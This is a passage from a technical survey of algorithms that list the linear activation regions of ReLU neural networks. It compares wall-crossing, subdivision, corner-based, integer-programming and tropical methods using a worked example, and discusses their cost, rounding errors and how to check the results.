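Otherwise, the search can miss regions, as it can with the network for max(−y, min(0, −x)), which has 5 proper activation regions. Crossing the left half of the horizontal axis switches five of the network's six neurons at once. Just above the axis, four of those five give the same inequality, y ≥ 0. Each copy follows from the other three, so the test marks all four as redundant and detects no wall there. A search that starts above the axis therefore stops after three regions and misses the two below.

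*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) avoids this problem by removing duplicate inequalities before testing, so the axis counts as a wall. To cross a wall, the algorithm recomputes the neurons' formulas layer by layer. Only neurons whose sum was zero along the whole wall can change state, and the algorithm sets them so that their inequalities hold on the far side. In the example, this correctly turns 010110 into 001001.

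Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a different test, reversing one inequality, keeping the others, and checking whether any point satisfies them all. If two inequalities are identical, reversing one leaves only the points on their shared boundary, so the test succeeds. The search can then cross the boundary by flipping the two neurons one at a time, but it also lists the boundary as a region, although it has no area.

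### How many neighbours a region has

Gaines and Bi also record which regions share a wall in a connectivity graph, which has a node for each region and an edge for each shared wall. The worked network's graph has 13 nodes and 19 edges. Each edge joins two regions, so a region has 2 × 19/13, or about 2.9, neighbours on average.

The average number of walls per region is at most 2d, however many neurons and layers the network has. Since each wall belongs to two regions, this means there are at most d times as many walls as regions.

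The proof adds the neurons one at a time, starting with the first layer. Suppose earlier boundaries cut the new neuron's boundary into p flat pieces, which meet along q creases or crossings. (In the plane, the pieces are segments and the q places are points.)

- Each piece cuts one region in two, so the number of regions rises by p.
- The pieces are themselves new walls, and each of the q places cuts an existing wall in two. The number of walls rises by p + q.

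The new boundary is a space of dimension d − 1 divided into pieces, so the theorem for dimension d − 1 gives q ≤ (d − 1)p. The neuron therefore adds at most p + (d − 1)p = dp walls, which is d times the number of regions it adds. This holds for every neuron, so the total number of walls added is at most d times the total number of regions added.

In the worked network, the three first-layer lines make 7 regions and 9 walls. The output neuron's boundary has 6 segments and 4 bends, so it adds 6 regions and 10 walls, which is within the theorem's limit of 12 added walls.

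The average number of neighbours per region gets close to the limit quickly. Gaines and Bi's trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons averaged 3.94 neighbours with two inputs, where the limit is 4, and 9.80 with five inputs, where it is 10. They also prove that the average rises with every neuron you add to the last layer or to a new layer after it. Every region has at least as many neighbours as d or the number of first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller.

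### How far apart regions can be

The diameter of the graph is the largest number of walls you have to cross to get from one region to another by the shortest route. For layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons, it is at most

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) − 1.

The bound holds because a straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so it passes through at most n₁ + 1 first-layer pieces. Within each piece, the second-layer boundaries are flat, so the line crosses each at most once. The same argument applies to each later layer. The number of inputs doesn't matter because a line is one-dimensional in any space. Gaines and Bi state the bound as (m + 1)ᴸ, where m is the width of the widest layer.

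For the worked network, the bound is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 and the diameter is 5. One of the longest routes goes from 0000 to 1110, which requires switching each first-layer neuron once and the output neuron twice.

For four layers of 16 neurons, the upper bound on the diameter is 83,520, but Gaines and Bi estimate diameters of only 81, 82, 76 and 71 for two, three, four and five inputs. The number of regions grows more than 2,000-fold from two inputs to five. The diameter estimates are probably too high, because each is the midpoint between an upper and a lower bound. In a single layer of 16 neurons, two regions far out in opposite directions lie on opposite sides of every hyperplane, so the diameter is exactly 16, but the estimates range from 19 to 23. Still, there is no sign that the diameter grows with the number of inputs in deep networks.

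Some researchers measure the distance between two regions by counting the neurons whose states differ. This count can be smaller than the number of crossings needed to get from one region to the other. The patterns 1100 and 1110 differ in one neuron, but their regions are three crossings apart. Gaines and Bi recommend counting crossings instead, since you may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once.

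### What the search costs

A network with 64 neurons takes 64 linear programs per region, or about 320 million for 5.03 million regions. Gaines and Bi spread the work over 32 processors, and their largest networks took up to 12 hours. At that pace, each processor solves at least 230 linear programs per second.

With five inputs, a region has at most 10 walls on average, so about 54 of the 64 tests only confirm that an inequality is redundant. Vincent and Schwager avoid many of these tests by using a bounding box, the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the region. Finding the box takes two linear programs per input. Any inequality that holds throughout the box is redundant, and this can be checked with simple arithmetic. In their tests, this method identified up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. With 64 neurons and five inputs, it could reduce the number of linear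 programs per region from 64 to about 25: 10 for the box, 10 for the walls and 5 for the remaining redundant inequalities. It would help less with unbounded regions, whose boxes are unbounded too.

The time per region also depends on the size of the network. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours, or 1.7 seconds per region, to list 93,298 regions of a network with only two inputs. That network predicts the motion of a taxiing aircraft and combines three networks, including one that generates a camera image and one that uses the image to steer. Gaines and Bi needed at most 0.3 processor-seconds per region for their 64-neuron networks. Different computers and solvers probably account for part of the gap.

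Xu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by working one layer at a time. Their algorithm first moves between the pieces made by the first layer. Inside each piece, it moves between the parts made by the second layer, and so on. It flips only neurons in the layer it is working on, and it records every pattern it has tested, including those that failed. In the worked network, this takes 14 tests instead of 52. Seven tests check the first-layer patterns other than the starting one, and the other seven check whether the output neuron's boundary cuts each of the seven pieces.

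The reduction in tests is smaller in larger networks but still useful. With four layers of 16 neurons, the method runs 16 tests instead of 64 for each final region, plus 16 for each coarser piece made by the first one, two or three layers. Gaines and Bi's trained networks with one, two and three such layers had 6,885, 269,000 and 1.78 million regions on five inputs. If the coarser pieces are about as numerous, the total number of tests falls from 320 million to about 113 million. But Xu and colleagues' method doesn't produce the whole connectivity graph. For example, it shows that the first-layer pieces 110 and 100 touch, but not which of the final regions inside them do.

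### Stopping early

All these searches produce complete regions as they run, so you can stop one at any time and keep the regions found so far. This helps most when you are looking for a single bad region. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that give collision warnings to unmanned aircraft. They checked whether a network could ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

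For two networks that could, their search found a case in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest exact method that processes whole layers at a time took 5 to 7 seconds. For two that couldn't, their search had to visit every relevant region and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the other method, which took 9 and 17.

### Breadth-first search and reverse search

The queue makes the procedure a breadth-first search, which visits regions in order of their distance from the start. The program has to store every pattern it finds, or it would visit the same regions repeatedly. For 5.03 million regions and 64 neurons, the patterns take only about 40 megabytes. The inequalities and formulas take more space, but the program can write them to disk because it doesn't use them again.

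Even for much longer lists, time is a tighter limit than memory. The patterns of all 1.5 trillion regions in the California Housing network would fill 24 terabytes, or a few large disks. If the 8 million regions that Gaines and Bi listed took 12 hours, the full list would take more than 250 years at the same rate.

Reverse search, which David Avis and Komei Fukuda published in 1996 (Avis, *Reverse Search*, 2008), lists the regions using almost no memory. You choose one region as the root and fix a rule that gives every other region exactly one parent among its neighbours. The rule must ensure that following parents always leads back to the root. From any region, the program enters a neighbour only if the current region is that neighbour's parent. When no such neighbours are left, it computes the current region's own parent and goes back there. It therefore lists each region exactly once without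 storing the regions it has already found. According to *Enumeration of Enumeration Algorithms* (2016), the memory needed for n hyperplanes and d inputs is proportional to n times d.

McGill University's *Reverse Search for Enumeration* describes a parent rule from Nora Sleumer. A linear program picks a unique point in each region, and the region's parent is the first region entered by the line from that point to the root's point. In the arrangement of the worked network's three first-layer lines, suppose the root is the middle triangle 110, with (0.2, 0.2) as its point. If the point for piece 101 is (2, −1/2), the line to the root crosses x + y = 1 before y = 0, so the parent of 101 is 100. Sleumer (1999) shows that for a fixed number of inputs, the running time is proportional to the number of hyperplanes times the number of regions, which is faster than Avis and Fukuda's version by a factor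 of n. The method is also easy to run on many processors, since they don't have to share a list of visited regions.

The rule always leads back to the root. Each step crosses a hyperplane that separates the region from the root, and a straight line never crosses the same hyperplane twice, so the number of separating hyperplanes falls by one at each step. This argument fails in a deep network because boundaries bend. For example, with 1100 as the root, the region 1110 differs from the root in one neuron, but its parent 1111 differs in two.

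But within a single region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so reverse search works there. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) adapts reverse search to list the regions one layer at a time.

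## Listing regions by splitting the input space or by integer programming

A program can also start with the whole input space as a single region and split it one neuron at a time. After the last neuron, the pieces are the activation regions. Some of these methods store only the corners and edges of the pieces, which avoids repeated work. With integer programming, a general-purpose solver does the search instead.

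### Cutting regions one neuron at a time

Region subdivision goes through the neurons layer by layer. For each new neuron, the program does the following in every region it has so far:

1. Compute the neuron's sum as an affine function, using the states of the earlier layers' neurons in that region.
2. Use a linear program to check whether the sum is zero anywhere in the region.
3. If it is, split the region into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. If it isn't, keep the region whole and record the neuron's state, which is the same throughout.

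For the worked network, the program starts with one region, the whole plane. The three first-layer lines raise the count to 2, 4 and then 7, and the output neuron's boundary raises it to 13. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14 checks, compared with 52 for the plain wall-crossing search.

Every intermediate region contains at least one final region, so each neuron needs at most one check per final region. In Gaines and Bi's trained networks with four layers of 16 neurons and five inputs, subdivision would take about 70 million checks if the number of regions grew evenly within each layer. Crossing walls took about 320 million linear programs.

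The program doesn't need a list of visited regions either, because two different branches can never produce the same region. It can follow one branch through all remaining neurons, write the finished region to disk and go back for the next branch. This way, it holds at most one waiting region per neuron at any time. It can also run different branches on different processors.

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, uses this recursive form. When a neuron's boundary misses a region, their pseudocode records a 0 instead of recording whether the neuron is on or off. For a deep network, a program also has to evaluate the neuron at some point in the region, because the next layer's formulas depend on the neuron's state.

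In a test with one layer of 128 random neurons and eight inputs, Balestriero and LeCun found 386,566 regions. Random sampling found 35% of them in the same computing time, although it found nearly all regions with only two inputs. These counts can't cover the whole input space, and the search was presumably limited to a bounded part of it. With 128 neurons and two inputs, the reported count is 127, but 128 different lines cut the plane into at least 129 regions, and lines in general position cut it into 8,257.

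### Running subdivision on many processors

The largest complete lists come from *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024), by Drammis, Berwick and colleagues at MIT. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons on images of handwritten characters with 196, 441 or 784 pixels. Their program listed all regions in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and found over a hundred million in the largest cases.

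Their program stores a witness point for each region, a point known to lie inside it. For each new neuron, the region must have a part on the witness's side of the neuron's boundary, so only one linear program is needed, to look for a point on the other side. In the worked network, the triangle 110 could have the witness (0.2, 0.2). The output neuron's sum there is −0.1, so the "off" part exists. The linear program then looks for a point of the triangle with x + y > 1/2 and may find (0.4, 0.3), which becomes the witness of the "on" part.

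The algorithm handles the first layer more simply, by testing every on/off pattern. This wastes little time if the layer has no more neurons than there are inputs, because nearly all the patterns then usually occur. A main program puts the patterns in a queue, and each of 99 workers takes one at a time, checks whether it occurs and, if so, subdivides its region using the second layer.

For a network with two layers of 15 neurons and 441 inputs, each pattern took 43 seconds on average. All 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns therefore take 1.4 million seconds of work, or about four hours with 99 workers. For the smallest networks, 99 workers were roughly a hundred times as fast as one. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten, while increasing the image size had a smaller effect.

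The time per pattern varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, so dividing the patterns equally among the workers in advance would have left some workers idle. Patterns with more neurons on took longer because they leave the second layer more directions in which to cut. The upper bound by Serra and colleagues, which relies on the same effect, is 614 million regions for two layers of 15 neurons. A count above a hundred million is within a factor of about six of that bound, whereas trained networks with few inputs have far fewer regions than their bounds allow.

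Drammis and colleagues also estimated the size of the biggest task by fitting a curve to their measurements. For layers of 15 neurons, the curve predicts that the fullest first-layer region contains about 1/7,000 of all final regions, so adding processors should keep shortening the run until there are several thousand. They only sketch how to handle a first layer with more neurons than inputs, where most patterns don't occur and the program needs another way to list the first layer's regions.

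*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines subdivision with wall-crossing. Each region of one layer becomes a separate job for the next layer, so processors don't have to share a queue. Within each job, the program crosses from one new region to its neighbours. Yarbrough and colleagues report that this is over 150 times as fast as competing tools, and they attribute the slowness of older methods partly to testing neurons one by one.

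Yarbrough and colleagues' method also works when many boundaries meet at one point. They need this because they use ReLU networks to prove that a controlled system settles at a target state, and many of the networks' boundaries pass through that state. One of their examples has eight neurons and 16 regions, which is how many regions eight lines through a single point make. Eight lines in general position would make 37.

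### Storing corners and edges instead of regions

Region subdivision repeats work where regions touch. In the worked network, the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0) belongs to two first-layer pieces, the triangle above it and the piece below. The output neuron's boundary crosses this edge at (1/2, 0), and a program that treats the pieces separately computes the crossing twice. With d inputs, an edge normally lies on d − 1 boundaries. A region touching the edge can be on either side of each boundary, so 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions share the edge, and with eight inputs the program does the same calculation 128 times.

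Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, removes this repetition by storing each corner and edge once and ignoring the regions. The method starts with a bounded box and takes five steps for each neuron:

1. Run all current corners through the network.
2. Note the sign of the new neuron's sum at each corner.
3. Pick out the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
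4. Put a new corner where the sum is zero on each of these edges, which splits the edge in two.
5. Join the new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face with a new edge.

No linear programs are necessary. Earlier boundaries can't cross the inside of an edge, so the neuron's sum is affine along it, and the values at the ends determine the crossing. If the sum is s₊ > 0 at the corner v₊ and s₋ < 0 at the corner v₋, the new corner is

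(s₊v₋ − s₋v₊) / (s₊ − s₋).

On the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output neuron's sum goes from −1/2 to 1/2, so the new corner is the midpoint.

Step 5 can identify faces from the signs alone, without a list of faces. For each edge, the program records one sign per neuron, with a zero for every boundary the edge lies on. Replacing one of the zeros with a plus or a minus gives the record of an adjacent face. A convex face that the new boundary cuts has exactly two split edges, so its record appears twice, and the program joins the two corners where those edges are split.

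These are the counts for the worked network in the square where x and y lie between −2 and 2:

| After adding | Corners | Edges | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| h1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| h2 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| h3 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| f | 21 | 33 | 13 |

If a network has two inputs, you can count its regions inside a convex box without building them, because the number of regions is always the number of edges minus the number of corners, plus 1.

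The steps are simple operations on large arrays, which suits graphics processors. Berzins handled millions of corners and edges in seconds on a consumer graphics card. For two inputs, the method was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, a region-subdivision program for two-dimensional slices. Part of the gap is due to hardware, because SplineCam keeps its graphs on an ordinary processor. The running time of Berzins's method is almost proportional to the number of corners, with a small extra factor because step 5 sorts the records to find pairs.

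Memory was the main limit in Berzins's tests, and the method is impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. The box adds to the problem. In the square above, 14 of the 21 corners lie on its border and are not the network's own corners. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners before any neuron cuts it. Berzins suggests using a simplex instead, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which has only d + 1 corners.

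Yarbrough and colleagues object that the output consists of corners, while their proofs need each region's inequalities. You can recover these from the region's signs, which give its activation pattern, by applying the layer-by-layer formulas. But building the regions from the edges takes much more memory, with up to about a hundred million records in some of Berzins's tests. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) needs only the walls between regions, and it reconstructs their signs from the edges to test whether a network's function is convex. *TetraSDF* (2025) extends edge subdivision to networks that first pass their input through a grid of tetrahedra, so the program must track the grid's cells as well as the neurons' boundaries.

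### Recovering everything from the signs at the corners

For almost all weights, the corners alone are enough to reconstruct all the regions, walls and edges, as Masden (2022) proves in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU Neural Networks*. With such weights, exactly d neurons have a sum of zero at a corner in d dimensions, d − 1 do along an edge, one does on a wall and none do inside a region. If you replace each zero at a corner with a plus or a minus, every combination of signs belongs to a region that meets the corner.

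The network in the worked example has seven corners of its own. In the sign column, 0 means that the sum is exactly zero, but in the patterns it still means that the unit is off.

| Corner | Signs of h1, h2, h3, f | Regions that meet there |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, −, − | 0000, 0100, 1000, 1100 |
| (1, 0) | +, 0, 0, + | 1001, 1011, 1101, 1111 |
| (0, 1) | 0, +, 0, + | 0101, 0111, 1101, 1111 |
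| (1/2, 0) | +, 0, −, 0 | 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101 |
| (0, 1/2) | 0, +, −, 0 | 0100, 0101, 1100, 1101 |
| (3/2, 0) | +, 0, +, 0 | 1010, 1011, 1110, 1111 |
| (0, 3/2) | 0, +, +, 0 | 0110, 0111, 1110, 1111 |

All 13 regions appear, including the ten unbounded ones, so the method doesn't need a box.

The corners also show which regions are neighbours. Replacing one of a corner's two zeros with + or − gives the signs of a wall. If 1100 and 1110 shared a wall, its signs would be +, +, 0, −, but no corner in the table gives these signs, so the two regions aren't neighbours. The activation patterns alone don't determine which regions are neighbours. Masden proves that two networks can have the same set of patterns even though their regions fit together differently.

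To find the corners, the program first solves for the point where each set of d first-layer boundaries meets. Then, in each region made by the earlier layers, it intersects the new layer's boundaries with one another and with the region's faces, and keeps a point only if its signs for the earlier layers agree with the region's. In the first-layer piece 100, for example, the output neuron's boundary is x = 1/2. This boundary meets the wall y = 0 at (1/2, 0), which is a corner. It also meets the line x + y = 1 at (1/2, 1/2), but the program rejects that point because h2 is on there and off in the piece.

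This procedure is robust to rounding errors. A computer that evaluates a neuron at a corner may get 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero, but the program can take the zeros from the equations it solved to find the corner. Rounding won't change the other signs as long as the regions are much larger than the rounding error. Comparing pairs of regions to see whether they touch doesn't have these safeguards.

The running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs. Masden's random test networks included networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 15 neurons, and networks with four inputs and two hidden layers of 8. The method also requires at least as many first-layer neurons as inputs. With fewer, every region contains a whole straight line, so the network has no corners. The networks of Drammis and colleagues have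 fewer first-layer neurons than inputs. Limiting the inputs to a box doesn't make corner-based methods practical for them, because a box in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

### Turning the network into an integer program

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Serra and colleagues use one 0/1 variable per neuron to record whether it is on. Let a be the previous layer's outputs, w and b the neuron's weights and bias, h its output and z its 0/1 variable. An extra variable h′ takes the value max(0, −w·a − b), the output of an opposite neuron that is on when this one is off. The constraints for the neuron are

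- w·a + b = h − h′
- h ≤ M·z
- h′ ≤ M·(1 − z)
- h ≥ 0 and h′ ≥ 0
- z is 0 or 1

where M is a number at least as large as the absolute value of the sum can ever be. If z = 1, the third line forces h′ to be 0, so h equals the sum, which therefore can't be negative. If z = 0, the second line forces h to be 0, and the sum can't be positive. The constraints thus reproduce the ReLU exactly, and each choice of 0s and 1s that the full set of constraints allows is an on/off pattern.

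A bounded domain lets you calculate M. For h3 in the square from −2 to 2, the sum x + y − 1 lies between −5 and 3, so 3 is large enough in the second line and 5 in the third. For later layers, Serra and colleagues add up the worst cases of the earlier ones. This gives 7/2 and 13/2 for the output neuron, though its sum actually lies between −5/2 and 3/2. Such bounds usually get looser with each layer, which slows the solver and makes rounding errors a bigger problem. In principle, a large enough M also works for the whole input space, because the program needs only one point from each region, but you would have to know in advance how large M must be.

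At a sum of exactly zero, z can be either 0 or 1, so the solver might count patterns that no input has. To prevent this, the program maximises an extra variable t with

t ≤ h + M·(1 − z)

for every neuron, so that t can't exceed the smallest output of any neuron that is on. Only patterns with a positive maximum count. Suppose two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Both could be "on" at x = 0, but t would be 0, so the program discards this pattern. It keeps the pattern with both off, which does occur at x = 0, so the count includes regions without area.

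The solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then fixes the variables one after another and drops a branch when the linear program has no solution. After finding one pattern, it continues in the same search tree until it has found them all. The tree resembles the one in region subdivision, but the solver can fix neurons in any order. However, because z can be fractional, the solver can continue searching a branch that contains no region, whereas every branch in region subdivision contains at least one.

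On Serra and colleagues' MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons, integer programming took a median time of half a second for layers of 1 and 21 neurons and 67 hours for layers of 19 and 3, using a machine with 40 processors. A network with 22 neurons has at most 4.2 million activation patterns, so the slowest case took at least 57 milliseconds per region. If the 441-input network of Drammis and colleagues had a hundred million regions, their 99 workers needed about 0.14 milliseconds per region. The data, solvers and computers differ, but the gap is large enough to make integer programming a poor choice for listing every region.

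### Tropical geometry

Tropical arithmetic replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition. A polynomial then becomes a maximum of affine functions, which is convex. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim showed in 2018 that ReLU networks compute differences of these polynomials, and Joyce and Verschelde turned this into an algorithm.

They split each weight matrix W into W₊ − W₋, where neither part has negative entries. If the previous layer's outputs are F − G, the next layer has

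- G_new = W₊G + W₋F
- H_new = W₊F + W₋G + b
- F_new = max(H_new, G_new)

and a neuron switches where its entries of H_new and G_new are equal. For the output neuron of the worked network, H_new is max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1/2 and G_new is 2 · max(0, x + y − 1). Both are convex, and the neuron's bent boundary consists of the points where they agree.

H_new − G_new is the neuron's ordinary sum, so this method produces the same inequalities as the layer-by-layer formulas but has to keep track of more matrices. The program searches the possible states as a tree, one layer at a time, instead of trying every pattern separately. As a listing method, the tropical form is therefore a variant of subdivision, and it is mainly useful for theory.

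The extra bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. In a published example, Joyce and Verschelde work out the region where the four neurons of a small network are on, on, on and off, but they add up the second layer's constants incorrectly. Their region contains the point (0.35, 0.2), where the third neuron is off because its sum is −6.2. With the correct constants, the inequalities have no solution, so this pattern never occurs. The arithmetic error doesn't affect the recurrences.

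For skip connections, they add W₋ times the skipped layers' outputs to G_new and W₊ times the same outputs to H_new, so the difference H_new − G_new gains W times those outputs. G_new may no longer be convex, but the algorithm uses only the difference. They counted the regions of networks with up to six layers of five neurons.

### Choosing a method

With two to about eight inputs, edge subdivision is the fastest way to get the geometry if the corners and edges fit in memory. Masden's method is better if you need the unbounded regions and all the ways in which regions meet. With hundreds of inputs, computing corners is infeasible, and region subdivision is the best choice if the network has only a few dozen neurons.

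Crossing walls remains useful if you want the graph of neighbouring regions, or to explore outwards from a particular input and stop early. Integer programming makes sense if you already have a solver and want to know whether any region meets some condition, because you can add the condition as another constraint.

Exact coincidences in the weights, such as several boundaries through one point, also limit the choice of method. Berzins's and Masden's methods assume there are none, but Hyperlyve allows them.

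| Method | What it returns | Time and memory | Parallel running | Bounded domain | Largest networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing walls | Regions, inequalities and neighbours | Up to one linear program per neuron and region; usually stores all patterns | Possible, but processors share a list of visited regions | Not needed | 64 neurons, 5 inputs, 5 million regions |
| Region subdivision | Regions and inequalities | At most one linear program per neuron and region; little memory if it follows one branch at a time | Easy | Optional | Two layers of 15, up to 784 inputs, over 100 million regions |
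| Edge subdivision | Corners and edges with their signs | Almost proportional to the number of corners; stores all corners and edges | Easy on a graphics processor | Needed | Four layers of up to 40; impractical above 8 inputs |
| Signs at corners | Corners, from which all faces follow | Polynomial in neurons, exponential in inputs | Possible within each layer | Not needed | Two layers of 15 with 2 inputs; two layers of 8 with 4 |
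| Integer programming | On/off patterns | Can grow exponentially even if there are few regions; stores a search tree | Depends on the solver | Needed in practice | 22 hidden neurons, 784 inputs |
| Tropical tree search | Regions and inequalities | Similar to region subdivision, with more matrices | Possible, since branches are independent | Not needed | Six layers of 5 |

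## Checking a list and working with part of one

Every listing method is exact in theory, but most programs run it with rounded numbers, so they can lose a region or add one that doesn't exist. Quick checks catch many of these errors. If you can't compute the full list, you can still get exact results on a line, a plane or a box, but you can learn less from them about the whole network than you might expect.

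### How rounding changes a list

Most methods repeatedly check whether a set of inequalities has a full-dimensional solution. Lezeau and colleagues do this with a linear program that tightens every inequality by the same amount ε and maximizes ε. The region is full-dimensional if the maximum is positive.

Suppose h3 in the worked network switched at x + y = 10⁻⁷ instead of x + y = 1. The first layer would still make seven pieces, but the middle triangle, 110, would be tiny, with a maximum ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. For 001, a pattern that no input has, the maximum would be about −3 × 10⁻⁸. A solver that allows errors of 10⁻⁶, a common default, can't distinguish the two patterns. A program that accepts every pattern with a maximum ε above −10⁻⁶ would list eight pieces, and one that requires at least 10⁻⁶ would list six.

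The right tolerance depends on how you scale the inequalities. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 1,000 leaves its boundary in place but can change ε. If you divide each inequality by the length of its weight vector, ε becomes the radius of the largest ball that fits in the region.

Some inequalities don't involve the input. In the quadrant x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, the output neuron's sum is always −1/2, so its inequality is 0 ≤ 1/2. If the last bias were 0, the inequality would be 0 ≤ 0, which can't hold with a positive margin ε, so the program would drop the whole quadrant. Lezeau and colleagues remove such inequalities before they solve the linear program.

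A wall-crossing search can miss a wall if its tolerance is bad. This often does no harm, because the worked network's 13 regions share 19 walls and 12 are enough to connect them. The search loses a region only if it misses every wall it could have entered through, so the lost regions are usually small. Degenerate weights are more dangerous because they can hide a whole boundary, as in the network for max(−y, min(0, −x)).

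*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) suggests exploring both states of a neuron whenever its sum is within a small tolerance of zero, such as 10⁻⁷. This is safe for proving bounds on a network's output because it misses no real case, but it can add empty regions to a count.

A program that merges regions only if their formulas are identical may count one linear region twice, because rounding can make equal formulas differ slightly. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. Activation patterns don't have this rounding problem because they consist of 0s and 1s.

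### Checking the result

With two inputs, the number of corners minus edges plus regions must equal 1, counting unbounded edges and regions. The worked network has 7 corners, 19 edges and 13 regions, and 7 − 19 + 13 = 1. With three inputs, corners minus edges plus walls minus regions must equal −1.

A program that misses a region but keeps its edges and corners fails this check. But any set of pieces that fit together passes, even the wrong set. If the program left out the output neuron, it would find 3 corners, 9 edges and 7 regions, and 3 − 9 + 7 is also 1.

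You can also test the program on networks with one layer, where the arrangement formula gives the right count for almost all weights. For 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87. They don't comment on the difference, but at least one run must have given a different count. If two of the 15 runs each missed one region, that would produce both this average and the reported standard deviation of 0.35, and the program would have missed about two regions in 100,000. Their counts for deep networks may have similar errors, which you couldn't detect with a formula.

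You can use random inputs to check the list for a deep network too, by running each input through the network and looking up its activation pattern in the list. If the list contains the patterns of all 10,000 random inputs from a box, you can be 95% confident that the missing regions fill less than 0.03% of the box, though there could still be many of them if they are small enough.

To find regions in the list that don't exist, we can take a point that the linear program found inside each listed region, run it through the network, and compare the pattern and output with the list. A wall-crossing search allows another test because it examines every wall from both sides. If the results from the two sides disagree, at least one is wrong.

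### Exact arithmetic

A computer stores each weight as a whole number times a power of two, so every weight is an exact fraction. A program that calculates with fractions throughout makes no rounding errors and needs no tolerance.

Exact arithmetic makes the numbers longer. A single-precision weight has 24 significant binary digits, and multiplying two numbers roughly adds their lengths. The coefficients of a formula in a four-layer network then need around 100 binary digits, and the coordinates of a region's corner need around 500 if the network has five inputs. Processors handle 64 binary digits in one step but need many steps for numbers this long. The software by Lezeau and colleagues lets you choose the type of number for its symbolic calculations. But one of the solvers it uses, HiGHS, works with rounded numbers, so exact coefficients don't guarantee that every test is exact.

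It usually takes less computation to search with an ordinary solver and check only its answers exactly. You can confirm that a region exists by putting the solver's point into the inequalities, and that a pattern doesn't occur by combining its inequalities into a contradiction. For 001 in the original network, adding x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 gives x + y ≤ 0, which contradicts x + y > 1. The solver can supply the multipliers for such a combination, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

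An exact list describes an idealised network, because the real one rounds its sums whenever it runs. Rounding can also affect training. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022) found no clear effect of numerical accuracy on the number of activation regions in ordinary networks. In networks designed to approximate x² and start with many regions, training with more accurate arithmetic preserved those regions much better.

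### When the search has to stop

Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions for both the California Housing network and the CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier has ten inputs and two layers of 64 neurons. If it has about as many regions as a network with one layer of 128 neurons, the total is around 250 trillion, and they listed about one in every 31 million of them.

Apart from rounding errors, each region on such a list is real and its formula is correct, so 8 million is a valid lower bound on the number of regions. Averages over the list are less useful because it isn't a random sample. To answer a particular question, it is often better to choose a part of the input space and list every region in it.

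### Exact counts along a line

Along a line, you can find every region without linear programs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, and later Qi and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Start with the whole segment as one interval.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, calculate its sum at both ends of each interval. The sum is affine in between, so opposite signs mean exactly one switch, and the two values determine where it is.
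3. Split the intervals at all the switches and go on to the next layer.

In the worked network, the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) crosses five activation regions: 0000, 1100, 1101, 1111 and 1110. The first layer splits the line at (0, 0), where h1 and h2 turn on, and at (1/2, 1/2), where h3 turns on. The output neuron's sum is −1/2 at (0, 0), 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2) and −1/2 at (1, 1), so the neuron turns on at (1/4, 1/4) and off at (3/4, 3/4).

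The total is at most the product of (width + 1) over all layers, by the same argument as the bound on the diameter. Here the limit is 4 × 2 = 8. For three layers of 64 neurons it is 274,625. Qi and colleagues found far smaller totals in every trained network they tested.

Qi and colleagues define the count as the smallest number of affine pieces, but their algorithm counts switches. On this line it would return five, even though f is zero in both 0000 and 1100 and so has only four pieces.

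The method often took Sotoudeh and Thakur only seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. They applied it to ACAS Xu, the collision-warning networks for aircraft, by varying the distance to an approaching plane. They found a stretch of the line where the output was "strong left", in the middle of a long range of "weak left", that their plot of sampled points had missed. They also calculated integrated gradients, which attribute a network's output to its inputs by averaging the gradient along a line. This average can be calculated exactly because the gradient is constant on each interval. The usual approximation by sampling had relative errors of 25–45% on three CIFAR-10 networks.

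Activation regions are convex, so a line never enters the same one twice. The number of regions it crosses is therefore a lower bound on the network's total, but a poor estimate of it. With eight inputs, 128 parallel hyperplanes make 129 regions, while 128 in general position make about 1.5 trillion. A line can cross at most 129 regions in either case.

### Two-dimensional slices

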